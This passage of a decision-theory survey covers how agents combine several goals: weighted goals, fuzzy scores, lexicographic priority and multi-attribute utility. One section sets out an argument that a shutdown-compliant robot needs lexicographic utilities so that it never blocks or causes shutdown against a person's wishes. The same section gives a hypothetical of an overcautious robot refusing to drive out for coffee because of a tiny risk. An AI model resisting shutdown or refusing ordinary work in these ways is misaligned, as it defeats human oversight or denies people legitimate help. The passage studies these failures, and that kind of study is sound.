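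Restricting the formulas and the signs of their weights also restricts the agent's attitude to risk. If the agent may use only conjunctions of unnegated goals, with no negative weights, then fulfilling two goals together is worth at least the sum of fulfilling each alone, so the agent never prefers Plan 4 to Plan 3. If it may use only disjunctions of unnegated goals, also with no negative weights, it never prefers Plan 3 to Plan 4. A designer who chooses one of these languages for its simplicity therefore rules out either correlation aversion or correlation loving before asking about any preferences.

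Full generality can also require many weights. Ten goals have 1,023 combinations, each of which may need its own weight. If only pairs of goals interact, 55 weights are enough, 10 for the single goals and 45 for the pairs. Uckelman and colleagues also study how hard it is to determine whether any outcome reaches a given utility. With weights on literals this is easy, because the agent can settle each condition separately. In some richer languages the problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Uckelman and colleagues leave aside how closely these lists resemble the way people think about their preferences, and how to get people to state the weights.

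### Counting only the largest weight

*Preference Modeling by Weighted Goals with Max Aggregation* (Uckelman and Endriss, 2008) uses the same kind of list but values each outcome by the largest weight among the formulas true in it, instead of the sum. This suits goals that can replace each other, such as bookings at two hotels for the same night. If A and B each have weight 1 and fulfilling neither is worth 0, fulfilling both is worth 1, the same as fulfilling one. Plans 1, 2 and 4 have expected utility 1 and Plan 3 has 0.5, so the agent avoids Plan 3.

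Conjunctions can again express every utility function if they may contain negations. Without negations, they express exactly those functions in which fulfilling more goals never makes an outcome worse. The weight of a conjunction here is the whole value of the combination, so the agent with desirabilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 would give a weight of 10 to "A and B", 6 to "A", 3 to "B" and 0 to a formula that is always true.

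This rule is a poor fit for goals whose values add up. Uckelman and Endriss prove that, under it, the list must have at least as many entries as there are different utilities. For example, ten goals worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, with no interactions, produce 1,024 different utilities. An agent that adds weights can represent these with ten entries, but one that takes the largest weight needs at least 1,024.

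When weights are not added, the ranking can also depend on whether the agent counts successes or failures. Under addition, the weights of the fulfilled and failed goals always sum to the same total, so maximising the fulfilled weight gives the same ranking as minimising the failed weight. Suppose instead that only the largest weight counts, and that goal A has weight 6 and goal B has weight 3. If outcomes are ranked by the most important goal fulfilled, fulfilling both is no better than fulfilling only A. If they are ranked by the most important goal failed, fulfilling both is better, because fulfilling only A leaves a failure of weight 3.

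An agent that first combines its goals, by adding the weights or taking the largest, and then averages the results by probability maximises expected utility. But weights that correctly rank outcomes that are certain might still misrank lotteries, because many different sets of numbers produce the same ranking of outcomes. This problem is more serious for degrees of truth.

### Goals that come true to a degree

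In the weighted languages a formula is either true or false, but a goal such as keeping costs reasonable can be met to a degree. Zhou and Zhang (2011), in *A Logical Study of Partial Entailment*, define partial success without numbers, for cases such as a student who wants top marks in mathematics and physics but gets them in only one. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

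Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, applied fuzzy logic to choice. Their goals and constraints have no sharp boundaries. For example, a constraint might be that a cost should not be substantially higher than some figure. Each alternative satisfies each goal and constraint to some degree, and its overall score is the lowest of these degrees. They called this way of combining goals and constraints their "confluence". The best alternative is the one with the highest score.

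*Truth as Utility* (Ruspini 1991) generalises the idea. For each goal, it assigns every outcome a number from 0 to 1, interpreted as the degree to which it is true that the outcome is satisfactory for that goal. Ruspini calls this a desirability measure, but it corresponds to fulfilment as defined here. Costs need no separate treatment, because "do not spend too much" is a goal just as "buy nice presents" is, and an outcome fulfils each to some degree.

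Ruspini uses a triangular norm to combine the degrees to which an outcome fulfils two goals into one score. This is a rule for "and" whose result does not depend on the order or grouping of the goals, never falls when a degree rises, and equals one degree when the other is 1. The table compares three such rules, the last from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. Each pair at the top gives the degrees to which an outcome fulfils A and B.

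| Rule | Score for degrees a and b | (0.6, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of a and b | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product | a × b | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the minimum, raising B from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves the combined score at 0.6, because A is still at 0.6. Ruspini describes the minimum as requiring both goals to meet minimum standards, and the product as letting success on one goal make up for failure on the other. The Łukasiewicz rule adds up the shortfalls. An outcome at (0.6, 0.7) falls short by 0.4 and 0.3, a total of 0.7, so its score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. As long as the shortfalls total less than 1, this rule ranks outcomes in the same order as adding the degrees would.

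The choice of rule can change the decision even when nothing is uncertain. An agent that uses the minimum prefers (0.6, 0.7) to (0.5, 1), while an agent that uses either of the other rules prefers (0.5, 1).

The other two rules give the four plans the same scores as the product does, 0.5 for Plan 3 and 0 for the rest, because every outcome of these plans fulfils each goal completely or not at all. So in all three logics, an agent whose overall goal is "A and B" sees no value in fulfilling one goal without the other. An agent that cares about A on its own must specify that separately, because the degree to which a goal is fulfilled doesn't measure how important the goal is.

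### When a degree is a utility

An agent that maximises the probability-weighted average of any of these scores also maximises expected utility, whichever rule for "and" it uses. But it isn't obvious that a degree of truth is the right number to average.

The rule used for "and" also determines how much risk the agent takes. Suppose the agent can either satisfy its two goals to degrees 0.6 and 0.7 for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives complete success on both or complete failure on both. The coin toss has an expected score of 0.5 under every rule. The certain outcome scores 0.6 under the minimum, so an agent using that rule chooses it. It scores 0.42 and 0.3 under the other rules, so agents using those choose the coin toss.

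Squaring all the scores would keep the ranking of outcomes that are certain, but under the minimum the certain outcome's score would drop to 0.36 and the agent would choose the coin instead. As with the gambles in the first section, averaging makes sense only if the sizes of the scores are meaningful, not just their order.

Haddawy and Hanks supplied such a meaning for a single goal. A utility of 0.7 means that the agent is indifferent between the partial success and a 70% chance of full success. With two goals, this leads to the product if each degree keeps its meaning whatever the level of the other goal, and if complete failure on either goal makes the outcome worthless. Given the outcome (0.6, 0.7), the agent can then exchange the 0.6 on A for a 60% chance of complete success on A and a 40% chance of complete failure. If A fails, the outcome is worth 0. If A succeeds, the agent can exchange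 the 0.7 on B for a 70% chance of complete success on B. The original outcome is therefore worth a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of complete success on both. An agent can still use the minimum or the Łukasiewicz score as a utility function, but it must then give up one of these assumptions.

Ruspini does not claim that degrees of fulfilment are utilities in this sense. *Truth as Utility* compares outcomes with an ideal for each goal, and leaves aside how useful it would be, in absolute terms, to reach that ideal. Another reason for caution is that researchers often obtain the degrees by asking people to mark a point on a scale from 0 to n and then dividing by n. Lorkowski and Kreinovich, in *Likert-Scale Fuzzy Uncertainty from a Traditional Decision Making Viewpoint*, conclude that the resulting numbers mix a person's probabilities and utilities. If so, an agent that averages them by probability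 may count the same uncertainty twice. *A Review of Fuzzy Sets in Decision Sciences* acknowledges that decision scientists often find the literature on fuzzy decision analysis debatable. A fuzzy score can serve as a utility only after somebody has checked it against the agent's choices between lotteries.

### Ranked goals and the continuity axiom

An agent may be unable or unwilling to put numbers on its goals but still be sure that one matters more than another. The strictest way to use such a ranking is lexicographic order, in which the agent compares two options on the most important goal and looks at the next goal only if they tie.

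Weights can reproduce a lexicographic ranking if outcomes are certain and there are finitely many goals, each of which either succeeds or fails. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, each goal outweighs all the lower ones together. Weighted and lexicographic agents can still choose differently between lotteries. With weights of 2 for A and 1 for B, a weighted agent prefers B for certain, worth 1, to a 40% chance of A, worth 0.8. A lexicographic agent prefers the chance of A, even if it is only 0.0001%.

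Suppose an agent compares lotteries first by the probability of A and then, if they tie, by the probability of B. It ranks Plan 1 first, Plans 3 and 4 equal second, and Plan 2 last. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the difference in their probabilities of A but can't reverse or eliminate it, and the same goes for B.

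Continuity fails. The agent prefers achieving only A to achieving only B, and achieving only B to achieving neither. Continuity therefore requires some lottery between achieving only A and achieving neither to be exactly as good as achieving only B. Let p be the probability of A in such a lottery. If p is above 0, the lottery is better than achieving only B because it gives A a higher probability. If p is 0, the lottery is certain to achieve neither goal, so it is worse.

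Therefore, no ordinary utility function can represent this agent. If u(B only) were between u(neither) and u(A only), some probability p would make the expected utilities equal.

The agent can still use a utility with two numbers, one for A and one for B. It averages each separately and compares the results lexicographically. The pair (a, b) can also be written as a × ω + b, where ω is larger than every ordinary number. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, which means that their number system includes infinitely large or infinitely small numbers. A lexicographic agent therefore maximises expected utility in a wider sense, on a scale where fulfilling A is worth infinitely more than fulfilling B.

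### An argument for infinite priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that some agents need a scale of this kind. They consider a robot that helps a person with tasks and should shut down when told to. It should never block a shutdown the person wants or cause one the person doesn't want, and it should otherwise do its tasks well. They also require that preferences about tasks do not depend on preferences about shutdown, or vice versa.

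Given this independence, the robot's utility is the sum of one part for shutdown and one for the tasks. Obeying the instruction must earn a bonus larger than anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. A large enough finite bonus works for a single task, but the possible gain grows with the number of tasks. If disobeying can gain up to 1 on each task, a bonus of 100 is too small for 101 tasks.

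Benavoli and colleagues keep compliance with the instruction separate from task value and rank the two lexicographically. The robot first compares options by whether they comply, and then by how well they do the tasks. Adding an infinite bonus for compliance to the task value would not work, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so a robot that obeyed would have no reason to do its tasks well. They connect this ranking with lexical priority in ethics, where one requirement comes before another if we must uphold it no matter how many violations of the other this involves.

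The argument assumes that the values of tasks add up without limit. If completing n tasks is instead worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ in total, the total never reaches 1, so a bonus of 1 outweighs any number of tasks, and the robot still has an ordinary utility function that satisfies continuity. One goal can therefore take priority over any number of lesser successes without being infinitely more valuable. The drawback is that each further task matters only half as much to the robot as the one before.

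A lexicographic robot prefers any improvement in the chance of compliance, however small, to a completed task, whereas with the bounded utility function the task is worth more than a sufficiently small improvement.

### How often lower goals count

This feature is also the main objection to lexicographic choice. In practice, two options rarely give exactly the same probability of fulfilling the most important goal, A, and any difference decides the choice. Suppose one option has a 90% chance of fulfilling A and is certain to fulfil B, while another has a 90.1% chance of fulfilling A and no chance of fulfilling B. A lexicographic agent takes the second, so B almost never affects what the agent chooses.

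Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" above every other goal. Driving always carries some risk of killing somebody, so the robot might refuse to drive out for coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about people, who will cross a street for ten dollars. Few people who say that safety comes first actually give it lexicographic priority.

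An obvious repair is to ignore small differences, but this can violate transitivity. Suppose the agent treats two options as tied on A if their probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, and consider three options:

- X has a 90.0% chance of A and a 100% chance of B.
- Y has a 90.6% chance of A and a 50% chance of B.
- Z has a 91.2% chance of A and no chance of B.

X and Y tie on A, so the agent prefers X to Y for its higher chance of B. It prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But Z beats X by 1.2 points on A, so the agent prefers Z to X, which makes its preferences cyclic.

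A fixed standard avoids circular preferences but violates independence. Suppose the agent regards A as secure at a probability of 99% or more, and treats all options below that level as tied on A. It prefers a 99% chance of A with no chance of B to a 98% chance of A with B for certain. Now suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the agent gets its chosen option or achieves neither goal. Both options then fall below the standard, so the agent chooses between them on B, and its preference reverses.

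Benavoli and colleagues defend a narrower use of lexicographic priority. They argue that the instruction to shut down is fairly clear and that people can prepare for the consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. In their model the robot decides only whether to shut down, so all the options that comply are exactly tied, and the robot chooses between them by the quality of the work. This answers the objection when compliance is certain. If every way of doing a task carried its own slight risk of damaging the off switch, the ties would disappear, and the robot would choose the way with the smallest risk, however badly it did the task. Lexicographic priority therefore works best for goals that the agent can fulfil with certainty.

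### Choosing which goals to pursue

Some logics use a ranking of goals to decide which of them an agent should pursue at all. In Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, an agent has three goals, in this order: always to be rich, to get a PhD at some point, and always to be happy. She knows that a PhD is incompatible with both of the others. To select her goals, she starts with all the courses of events that she considers possible and goes down the list:

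1. She keeps only the courses in which she is always rich.
2. None of these includes a PhD, so she skips that goal for now.
3. In some of them she is always happy, so she keeps only those.

She therefore pursues wealth and happiness. If she then goes bankrupt, wealth becomes impossible and she goes through the list again. This time she selects the PhD and has to skip happiness. Khan and Lespérance keep skipped goals on the list so that the agent can select them later if circumstances change. An earlier version of the account, *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, adds subgoals, such as working hard to be rich, which the agent should drop when she drops the goal they serve.

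Khan and Lespérance say that their agent maximises her utility, by which they mean that she always pursues the best consistent set of goals according to her ranking. Their account contains no probabilities and no utility function. A goal enters the set if at least one course of events she considers possible would fulfil it together with the goals she has already selected.

Of the four plans, only Plan 3 could achieve both goals. Because achieving both is possible, an agent who ranks A above B selects both, which leaves her with Plan 3 even though Plan 1 is certain to achieve A, her more important goal. She would select the same goals if Plan 3 had only a one-in-a-million chance of success. The procedure is a reasonable way to choose between conflicting goals, but an agent who faces risk also needs to consider how likely each plan is to succeed.

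### Cautious and optimistic choice

*Using arguments for making decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2004) combines ranked goals with ranked beliefs. It uses possibilistic logic to give each goal a priority and each piece of knowledge a level of certainty. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1 on which only the order matters. Subtracting each value from 1 reverses the scale.

The score of an outcome depends on the most important goal that fails in it. If every goal succeeds, the score is 1. Otherwise it is 1 minus the priority of that goal. Each outcome of an option also has a plausibility, which is 1 if nothing the agent knows counts against it. Amgoud and Prade then define two values for an option:

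- The cautious value is the lowest, over all outcomes, of max(score, 1 − plausibility). It is low if some outcome is both bad and plausible.
- The optimistic value is the highest, over all outcomes, of min(score, plausibility). It is high if some outcome is both good and plausible.

They illustrate this with a person deciding whether to take an umbrella under a cloudy sky. Staying dry has priority 1, and carrying nothing has priority 0.3. The belief that clouds bring rain has certainty 0.8, so rain has plausibility 1 and no rain has plausibility 0.2. With the umbrella, the person stays dry but has to carry it, so the score is 0.7 in any weather, and the cautious and optimistic values are both 0.7. Without it, the score is 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, so the cautious value is 0 and the optimistic value is 0.2. Both criteria favour taking the umbrella. If the certainty of rain fell to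 0.1, the optimistic value of leaving it at home would rise to 0.9, while the cautious value would still be 0.

Amgoud and Prade show that the cautious value of a decision equals the strength of the best argument for it. An argument's strength is limited by its least certain premise and by the goals it secures. The person can therefore explain the choice by giving that argument, for example that the umbrella is certain to keep off the rain and that staying dry matters most.

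For the four plans, let goal A have priority 1 and goal B have priority 0.5. Fulfilling both goals then scores 1, fulfilling only A scores 0.5, and the other two outcomes score 0. Both results of a fair coin are fully plausible.

| Plan | Cautious value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: A only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan 2: B only | 0 | 0 |
| Plan 3: both or neither | 0 | 1 |
| Plan 4: A only or B only | 0 | 0.5 |

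A cautious agent chooses Plan 1, and an optimistic agent chooses Plan 3. The cautious agent is indifferent between Plans 2, 3 and 4 because each may leave A unfulfilled, and once A has failed, it makes no difference whether B succeeds. A lexicographic agent would use B to break ties.

Neither value is an expected utility. If the agent regards every outcome with some chance of happening as fully plausible, the cautious value is the score of the worst possible outcome, and continuity fails. Fulfilling both goals scores 1, fulfilling only A scores 0.5, and fulfilling neither scores 0. Any gamble between both and neither scores 0, however good the odds, so no such gamble is exactly as good as fulfilling only A. Mixing two plans with the same bad outcome can also remove a strict preference between them. The cautious agent prefers Plan 1 to Plan 2, but if a coin toss may replace either plan with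 complete failure, both options score 0. An expected utility maximiser who preferred Plan 1 would still prefer a half chance of it to a half chance of Plan 2.

Other researchers have given these criteria axioms modelled on those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The case for the criteria is strongest when the agent can rank its beliefs by certainty but has no probabilities. Even then, separate rankings of certainty and priority are not enough. Amgoud and Prade assume that both share one scale, and the optimistic person's decision about the umbrella depends on whether the certainty of rain is higher or lower than the priority of having nothing to carry. An agent that can make such comparisons has already begun to trade its goals off against its uncertainty. Even if the agent knows some odds, such as those of a fair coin, the cautious criterion gives it no way to use them.

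## When several goals fit into one utility function

An agent that knows the probability of each outcome, and how much of one goal it would give up for another, can combine all its goals into one utility function. Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa and others developed multi-attribute utility theory in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory explains when the agent can build that function from separate judgements about each goal.

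The theory measures each goal with an attribute, which Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines as a scale that shows how far an outcome achieves an objective. For a firm, one attribute might be annual profit in dollars. An outcome is then a list of levels, one for each attribute. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, points out that the axioms of expected utility, and the method of measuring utility with lotteries, apply in the same way for any number of attributes. Having several goals therefore does not by itself conflict with expected utility maximisation.

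The agent must choose its attributes carefully. Fishburn (1977), in *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories*, warns that a list of attribute levels can miss something about an option as a whole, because any two options with the same levels count as equally good. The agent can also count the same thing twice. In an example from Abbas, a house buyer who already counts the total cost of a house should not also count its maintenance cost, unless low maintenance matters for another reason, such as pride.

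### Value functions and utility functions

If the outcome of every option is certain, the agent only needs a value function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. Every utility function is a value function, but ranking lotteries by their expected value would misrank some of them under most value functions, because only the order of a value function's numbers is meaningful.

Suppose two agents have the same two goals, A and B. Both agents like fulfilling both goals best and fulfilling neither least, and find A alone and B alone equally good. On a utility scale from 0 for neither goal to 1 for both, the first agent gives each goal alone 0.3 and the second gives each 0.7. The same value function fits both agents, and they make the same choices whenever outcomes are certain. But if we offer them a choice between A alone and a coin toss that fulfils either both goals or neither, the first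 agent takes the coin toss and the second takes A.

Abbas describes a way to build a utility function in two steps, which separates trade-offs from risk. In an example adapted from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, a patient considering surgery cares about consumption, x, and health, y, where y runs from 0 for instant painless death to 1 for current health. The patient first settles the trade-off between them, using the value function

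V = x × y^η.

If η is 2, about 2% more consumption makes up for a 1% loss of health. The patient then answers questions about lotteries over V alone, and the answers determine how to convert V into a utility function. Together, the two steps determine the patient's attitudes to both health risks and money risks, so the patient cannot choose those attitudes separately.

An agent with several goals can satisfy the axioms, but it has more ways to violate them. For example, it might compare two options attribute by attribute and add up the differences, perhaps giving small differences less than proportional weight. Fishburn reports a result by the psychologist Amos Tversky that, with three or more attributes, this method yields transitive preferences only if each difference counts in proportion to its size. In that case, scoring each option separately and adding up the scores gives the same preferences.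 Fishburn also remarks that every defensible example of intransitive preferences he knew of involved several attributes.

### Three kinds of independence

An agent that cares about many attributes faces far too many possible outcomes to score one by one, but it can avoid most of this work if its preferences about some attributes do not depend on the others. Three conditions of this kind matter most. They are separate from the independence axiom, and an agent can violate all three without being irrational. A job seeker who cares about salary, holiday and commuting time can illustrate them.

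**Preferential independence** concerns outcomes that are certain. Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if the agent's preferences between combinations of the two do not depend on the levels of the rest. To test this, we can ask the agent whether they would give up 5,000 dollars of salary for five more days of holiday, and whether their answer would change if the commute were an hour longer.

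An attribute is **utility independent** of the others if the agent's preferences between lotteries over it stay the same whatever levels the others are fixed at. One test is to ask the agent what guaranteed salary would be as good as a coin toss between 40,000 and 80,000 dollars, first with ten days of holiday and then with thirty. If salary is utility independent of holiday, the two answers are the same. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, arrived at the condition by generalising the idea that attitudes to risk on one attribute do not depend on the others.

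**Additive independence** holds if an agent's preferences between lotteries over several attributes depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels taken separately, and not on which levels occur together. Suppose a job seeker is offered two coin tosses. One gives either a high salary with a long holiday or a low salary with a short holiday. The other gives either a high salary with a short holiday or a low salary with a long holiday. Both give a one-half chance of a high salary and a one-half chance of a long holiday, so additive independence requires the job seeker to be indifferent between them, and likewise for any other levels of salary and holiday.

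Additive independence is the most demanding of the three conditions. For two yes-or-no goals, it requires the agent to be indifferent between Plan 3 (both goals or neither) and Plan 4 (A only or B only). Utility independence is much easier to satisfy for such goals. A lottery over A alone is a probability of fulfilling A, so the condition holds as long as the agent prefers to fulfil A whether or not B is fulfilled.

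When attributes have many levels, even utility independence can fail. Abbas gives the example of a cancer patient who cares about quality of life and about consumption of up to a million dollars. At full quality of life, the patient finds a coin toss between nothing and a million dollars as good as 500,000 dollars for certain. At a quality of life of 0.2, the coin toss is worth only about 410,000 dollars under the same utility function, so the patient is more averse to financial risk when ill.

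### The additive and multiplicative forms

If additive independence holds, the utility function for two attributes is a weighted sum:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂, with k₁ + k₂ = 1.

Here u₁ and u₂ are separate utility functions for the two attributes, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and k₁ and k₂ are the weights. Fishburn in 1965 and the economist Robert Pollak in 1967 independently derived this additive form from axioms. Fishburn later proved that it holds exactly when the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute the same probabilities. If every combination of levels is possible, testing coin tosses is enough. (John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from different premises, which a later section discusses.)

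If the two attributes are only utility independent of each other, the formula needs one more term. Keeney proved this in 1971. In a short version of the argument, the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Let k₁ be the utility of having the first attribute at its best and the second at its worst, and let k₂ be the utility of the reverse.

1. Hold the first attribute at its worst level. By utility independence, utility rises in proportion to u₂, from 0 to k₂, so it equals k₂u₂.
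2. Hold the first attribute at its best level. Utility now rises from k₁ to 1, so it equals k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂.
3. Hold the second attribute at any level. Utility rises in proportion to u₁ from the first of these amounts to the second, so u = k₂u₂ + u₁ × [k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂ − k₂u₂].

Multiplying out gives

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

The last term is the interaction between the goals. If the weights sum to 1, this term is zero and the utility function is additive. For the agent with desirabilities 10, 6, 3 and 0, dividing by 10 gives k₁ = 0.6, k₂ = 0.3 and an interaction of 0.1. These are one tenth of the weights the agent gave to the weighted formulas "A", "B" and "A and B".

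For three or more attributes, Keeney's theorem needs one attribute that is utility independent of all the others, and each pair that includes this attribute has to be preferentially independent of the rest. The utility function is then either additive or multiplicative, which means that

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁) × (1 + kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ),

where the constant k makes the best outcome's utility equal 1. If the weights sum to less than 1, k is positive. If they sum to more than 1, k is between −1 and 0. For example, three yes-or-no goals with weights of 0.2 each give k ≈ 2.81. Fulfilling one goal is then worth 0.2, fulfilling two is worth 0.51 and fulfilling all three is worth 1, so each goal adds more than the one before.

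Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, argues that people can reasonably be expected to check these conditions, because each one involves only a trade-off between two attributes or a lottery over one attribute. The form also requires few inputs. An agent with ten attributes needs ten separate utility functions and ten weights, and it can calculate k from the weights.

This form is limited because a single constant, k, determines every interaction between goals. If k is positive, all the goals reinforce each other, and if k is negative, they all partly replace each other. A photographer who wants a camera and two lenses fits neither pattern, because a lens is worth more with a camera but less with another lens. If each attribute is utility independent of all the others but the further conditions fail, a more general multilinear form still applies. It has a separate constant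 for every combination of attributes, so it can represent the photographer's preferences.

People have used both forms. Keeney describes a study by Yntema and Klem in which twenty US Air Force pilots judged how safe it was to land with different levels of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The multilinear form for these three attributes required eight constants. Each pilot then chose one situation from each of forty pairs, and Yntema and Klem judged that the utility functions matched these choices satisfactorily. Keeney also assessed the preferences of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance running short against letting blood go out of date. The nurse had no scientific training, but Keeney verified utility independence and built a utility function that seemed to represent the nurse's preferences reasonably well.

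### Goals that complement or replace each other

The two-goal formula can now be applied to the four plans. The table gives their expected utilities when both goals have the same weight.

| Plan | Weights 0.3 | Weights 0.5 | Weights 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: A only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Plan 2: B only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Plan 3: both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan 4: A only or B only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

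Plan 3 is worth 0.5 whatever the weights, because it gives an even chance of the best and the worst outcome. With weights of 0.3, the interaction is +0.4. B adds 0.3 on its own but 0.7 once A is fulfilled, so the goals complement each other, and the agent prefers an even chance of both or neither to being sure of one. With weights of 0.7, the interaction is −0.4. B adds 0.7 on its own but only 0.3 once A is fulfilled, so the goals partly replace each other, and the agent prefers being sure of one to Plan 3.

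A negative interaction can also come from risk aversion. Suppose A and B are two payments of 100 dollars, and only the total matters. Neither payment makes the other less useful in any ordinary sense, since they add up to 200 dollars. Plan 3 is a gamble between 200 dollars and nothing, while Plan 4 gives 100 dollars for certain, so a risk-averse person prefers Plan 4. If the person's utility is the square root of the total, each payment alone has a utility of √100/√200, or about 0.71, and the weights are close to those in the last column. Abbas makes a similar point about payments in successive years, whose discounted values can add up while their utilities multiply. The agent needs only the sign of the interaction to choose between Plans 3 and 4, but the sign does not show whether the interaction comes from the goals or from the agent's attitude to risk.

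People can easily put an interaction into an additive score by accident. In the textbook *Making Good Choices*, a couple choose between three honeymoons by adding up weighted scores from −10 to 10 on seven criteria, with price weighted at 0.38. Europe has a 25% risk of a strike, Hawaii a 20% risk of flu and the Caribbean a 33% risk of violent weather. Europe has the highest expected utility at 2.06, followed by the Caribbean at 1.77 and Hawaii at 0.57.

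However, the textbook lowers the score for price to −6 for the strike and −10 for the other disasters, although the couple pay the same either way. If each package keeps its original score for price, the Caribbean beats Europe by 4.29 to 3.11. The couple may well mind paying for a ruined honeymoon more than paying for a good one. If so, the value of a low price depends on how the honeymoon goes, and they should model that interaction explicitly.

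### Finding the weights

Each weight in the formula is the utility of an outcome with that weight's attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst. To find k₁, the weight on the first attribute, an analyst can ask the decision maker to compare getting the outcome for that attribute for certain with a gamble that gives either the best level on every attribute or the worst level on every attribute. If the decision maker finds the two equally good when the chance of the best result is 30%, then k₁ = 0.3.

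People often find it easier to compare attributes directly. In swing weighting, they imagine every attribute at its worst level, choose the one they would most like to raise to its best, and rate the other improvements against that improvement. In the trade-off method, they look for two outcomes they consider equally good. Suppose the best salary with the shortest holiday is as good as the worst salary with twenty days of holiday. If twenty days has a utility of 0.5 on the holiday scale, the weight on salary is half the weight on holiday. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* tested both methods, along with direct ratios of importance and pricing each attribute in money, on 200 people who weighted the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites.

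Comparisons between outcomes that are certain determine only the ratios between weights. If two improvements are equally attractive, the weights could both be 0.3 or both be 0.7, so the comparisons don't determine the agent's attitude to Plans 3 and 4. Many analysts scale the weights to sum to 1, which assumes additive independence. Checking that assumption requires asking the agent at least one question about a lottery.

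### Why importance depends on range

We can't say how important each goal is until we know which of its levels count as best and worst. Air is more important than money if the worst level is suffocation, but a small difference in rent may matter more when the choice is between two well-ventilated offices. Abbas makes the related point that the amount of money needed to compensate for a loss of air depends on how much air is left.

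Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows how ignoring an attribute's range can lead to a bad choice. A buyer choosing among three cars gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs 16,100 dollars, the Saturn 16,000 and the Cavalier 15,900. On the other three attributes, the Accord is the best car and the Cavalier is the worst or joint worst. If the best car on each attribute scores 10 and the worst scores 0, the Cavalier gets 7.0, the Saturn 4.1 and the Accord 3.0. The Cavalier wins because the 200 dollars it saves over the Accord count as the full 10 points on price.

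When an attribute's range shrinks, its weight should shrink in proportion. Monat calculates that a full correction would reduce the weight on price to about 0.18, with 0.21 on fuel economy and 0.31 each on performance and style. The Accord then beats the Cavalier by 8.2 to 1.8.

In experiments, people adjust their weights too little for range. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to range, while swing weights and trade-offs responded less than they should. Monat reports the results on an index from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. A correction of 0.62 would leave the car buyer with a weight of about 0.51 on price, and the Cavalier would still score higher, by 5.1 to 4.9.

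Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, suggest one explanation: people judge importance over a plausible range they already have in mind, and see no reason to change their weights when a few options are added or removed. Monat therefore proposes to keep the importance weights and change the scales. Buyers would set the ends of each scale from their own experience. For a television, 6,000 dollars might score 0 and 4,000 might score 10. Sets at 5,200 and 5,050 dollars then score 4.0 and 4.75, instead of the 0 and 10 they would score if the scale ran only between the options on offer.

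This works if the range on the scale is the one the buyer had in mind when judging importance. But von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights based on other ranges. It is safer to state both ends of the range in the question, for instance by asking whether saving 200 dollars matters more than moving from the worst style to the best, and then to check the answer with a trade-off. Trade-offs need care too. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, identifies 12 important mistakes that people frequently make.

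### The objection from plural values

Some people object to putting different values on any single scale. They argue that health, friendship and money matter in different ways, and that gaining more of one does not make up for losing another. Giving friendship a weight of 0.3 and money a weight of 0.2 seems to treat both as amounts of some common good, which may not exist.

Defenders of the theory reply that the scale only records preferences. A weight of 0.3 on A records which lottery the agent finds exactly as good as A alone, not how much of something A contains. Keeney, in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, describes a utility function as a model that quantifies preferences. Two people can have the same utility function for different reasons, and someone who chooses the option with the highest expected utility can still regret missing what the other option would have brought.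 If that regret matters to the agent, it belongs in the description of the outcome.

There is also the practical reply that an official who sets a limit on pollution has to accept some cost for some benefit, with or without a formula. *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that putting values on several environmental attributes is problematic, but argues that not doing so is even more problematic.

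The first reply answers the charge that a single scale requires a single kind of value, though it assumes that the agent has definite preferences to record. Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, describe how a confused decision maker can probe "his true feelings" to make trade-offs between "incommensurable objectives". But if people give different weights when an analyst changes the method or the range, some of them may have had no settled feelings about the trade-off beforehand, and the questions may have helped create the preferences the analyst then recorded.

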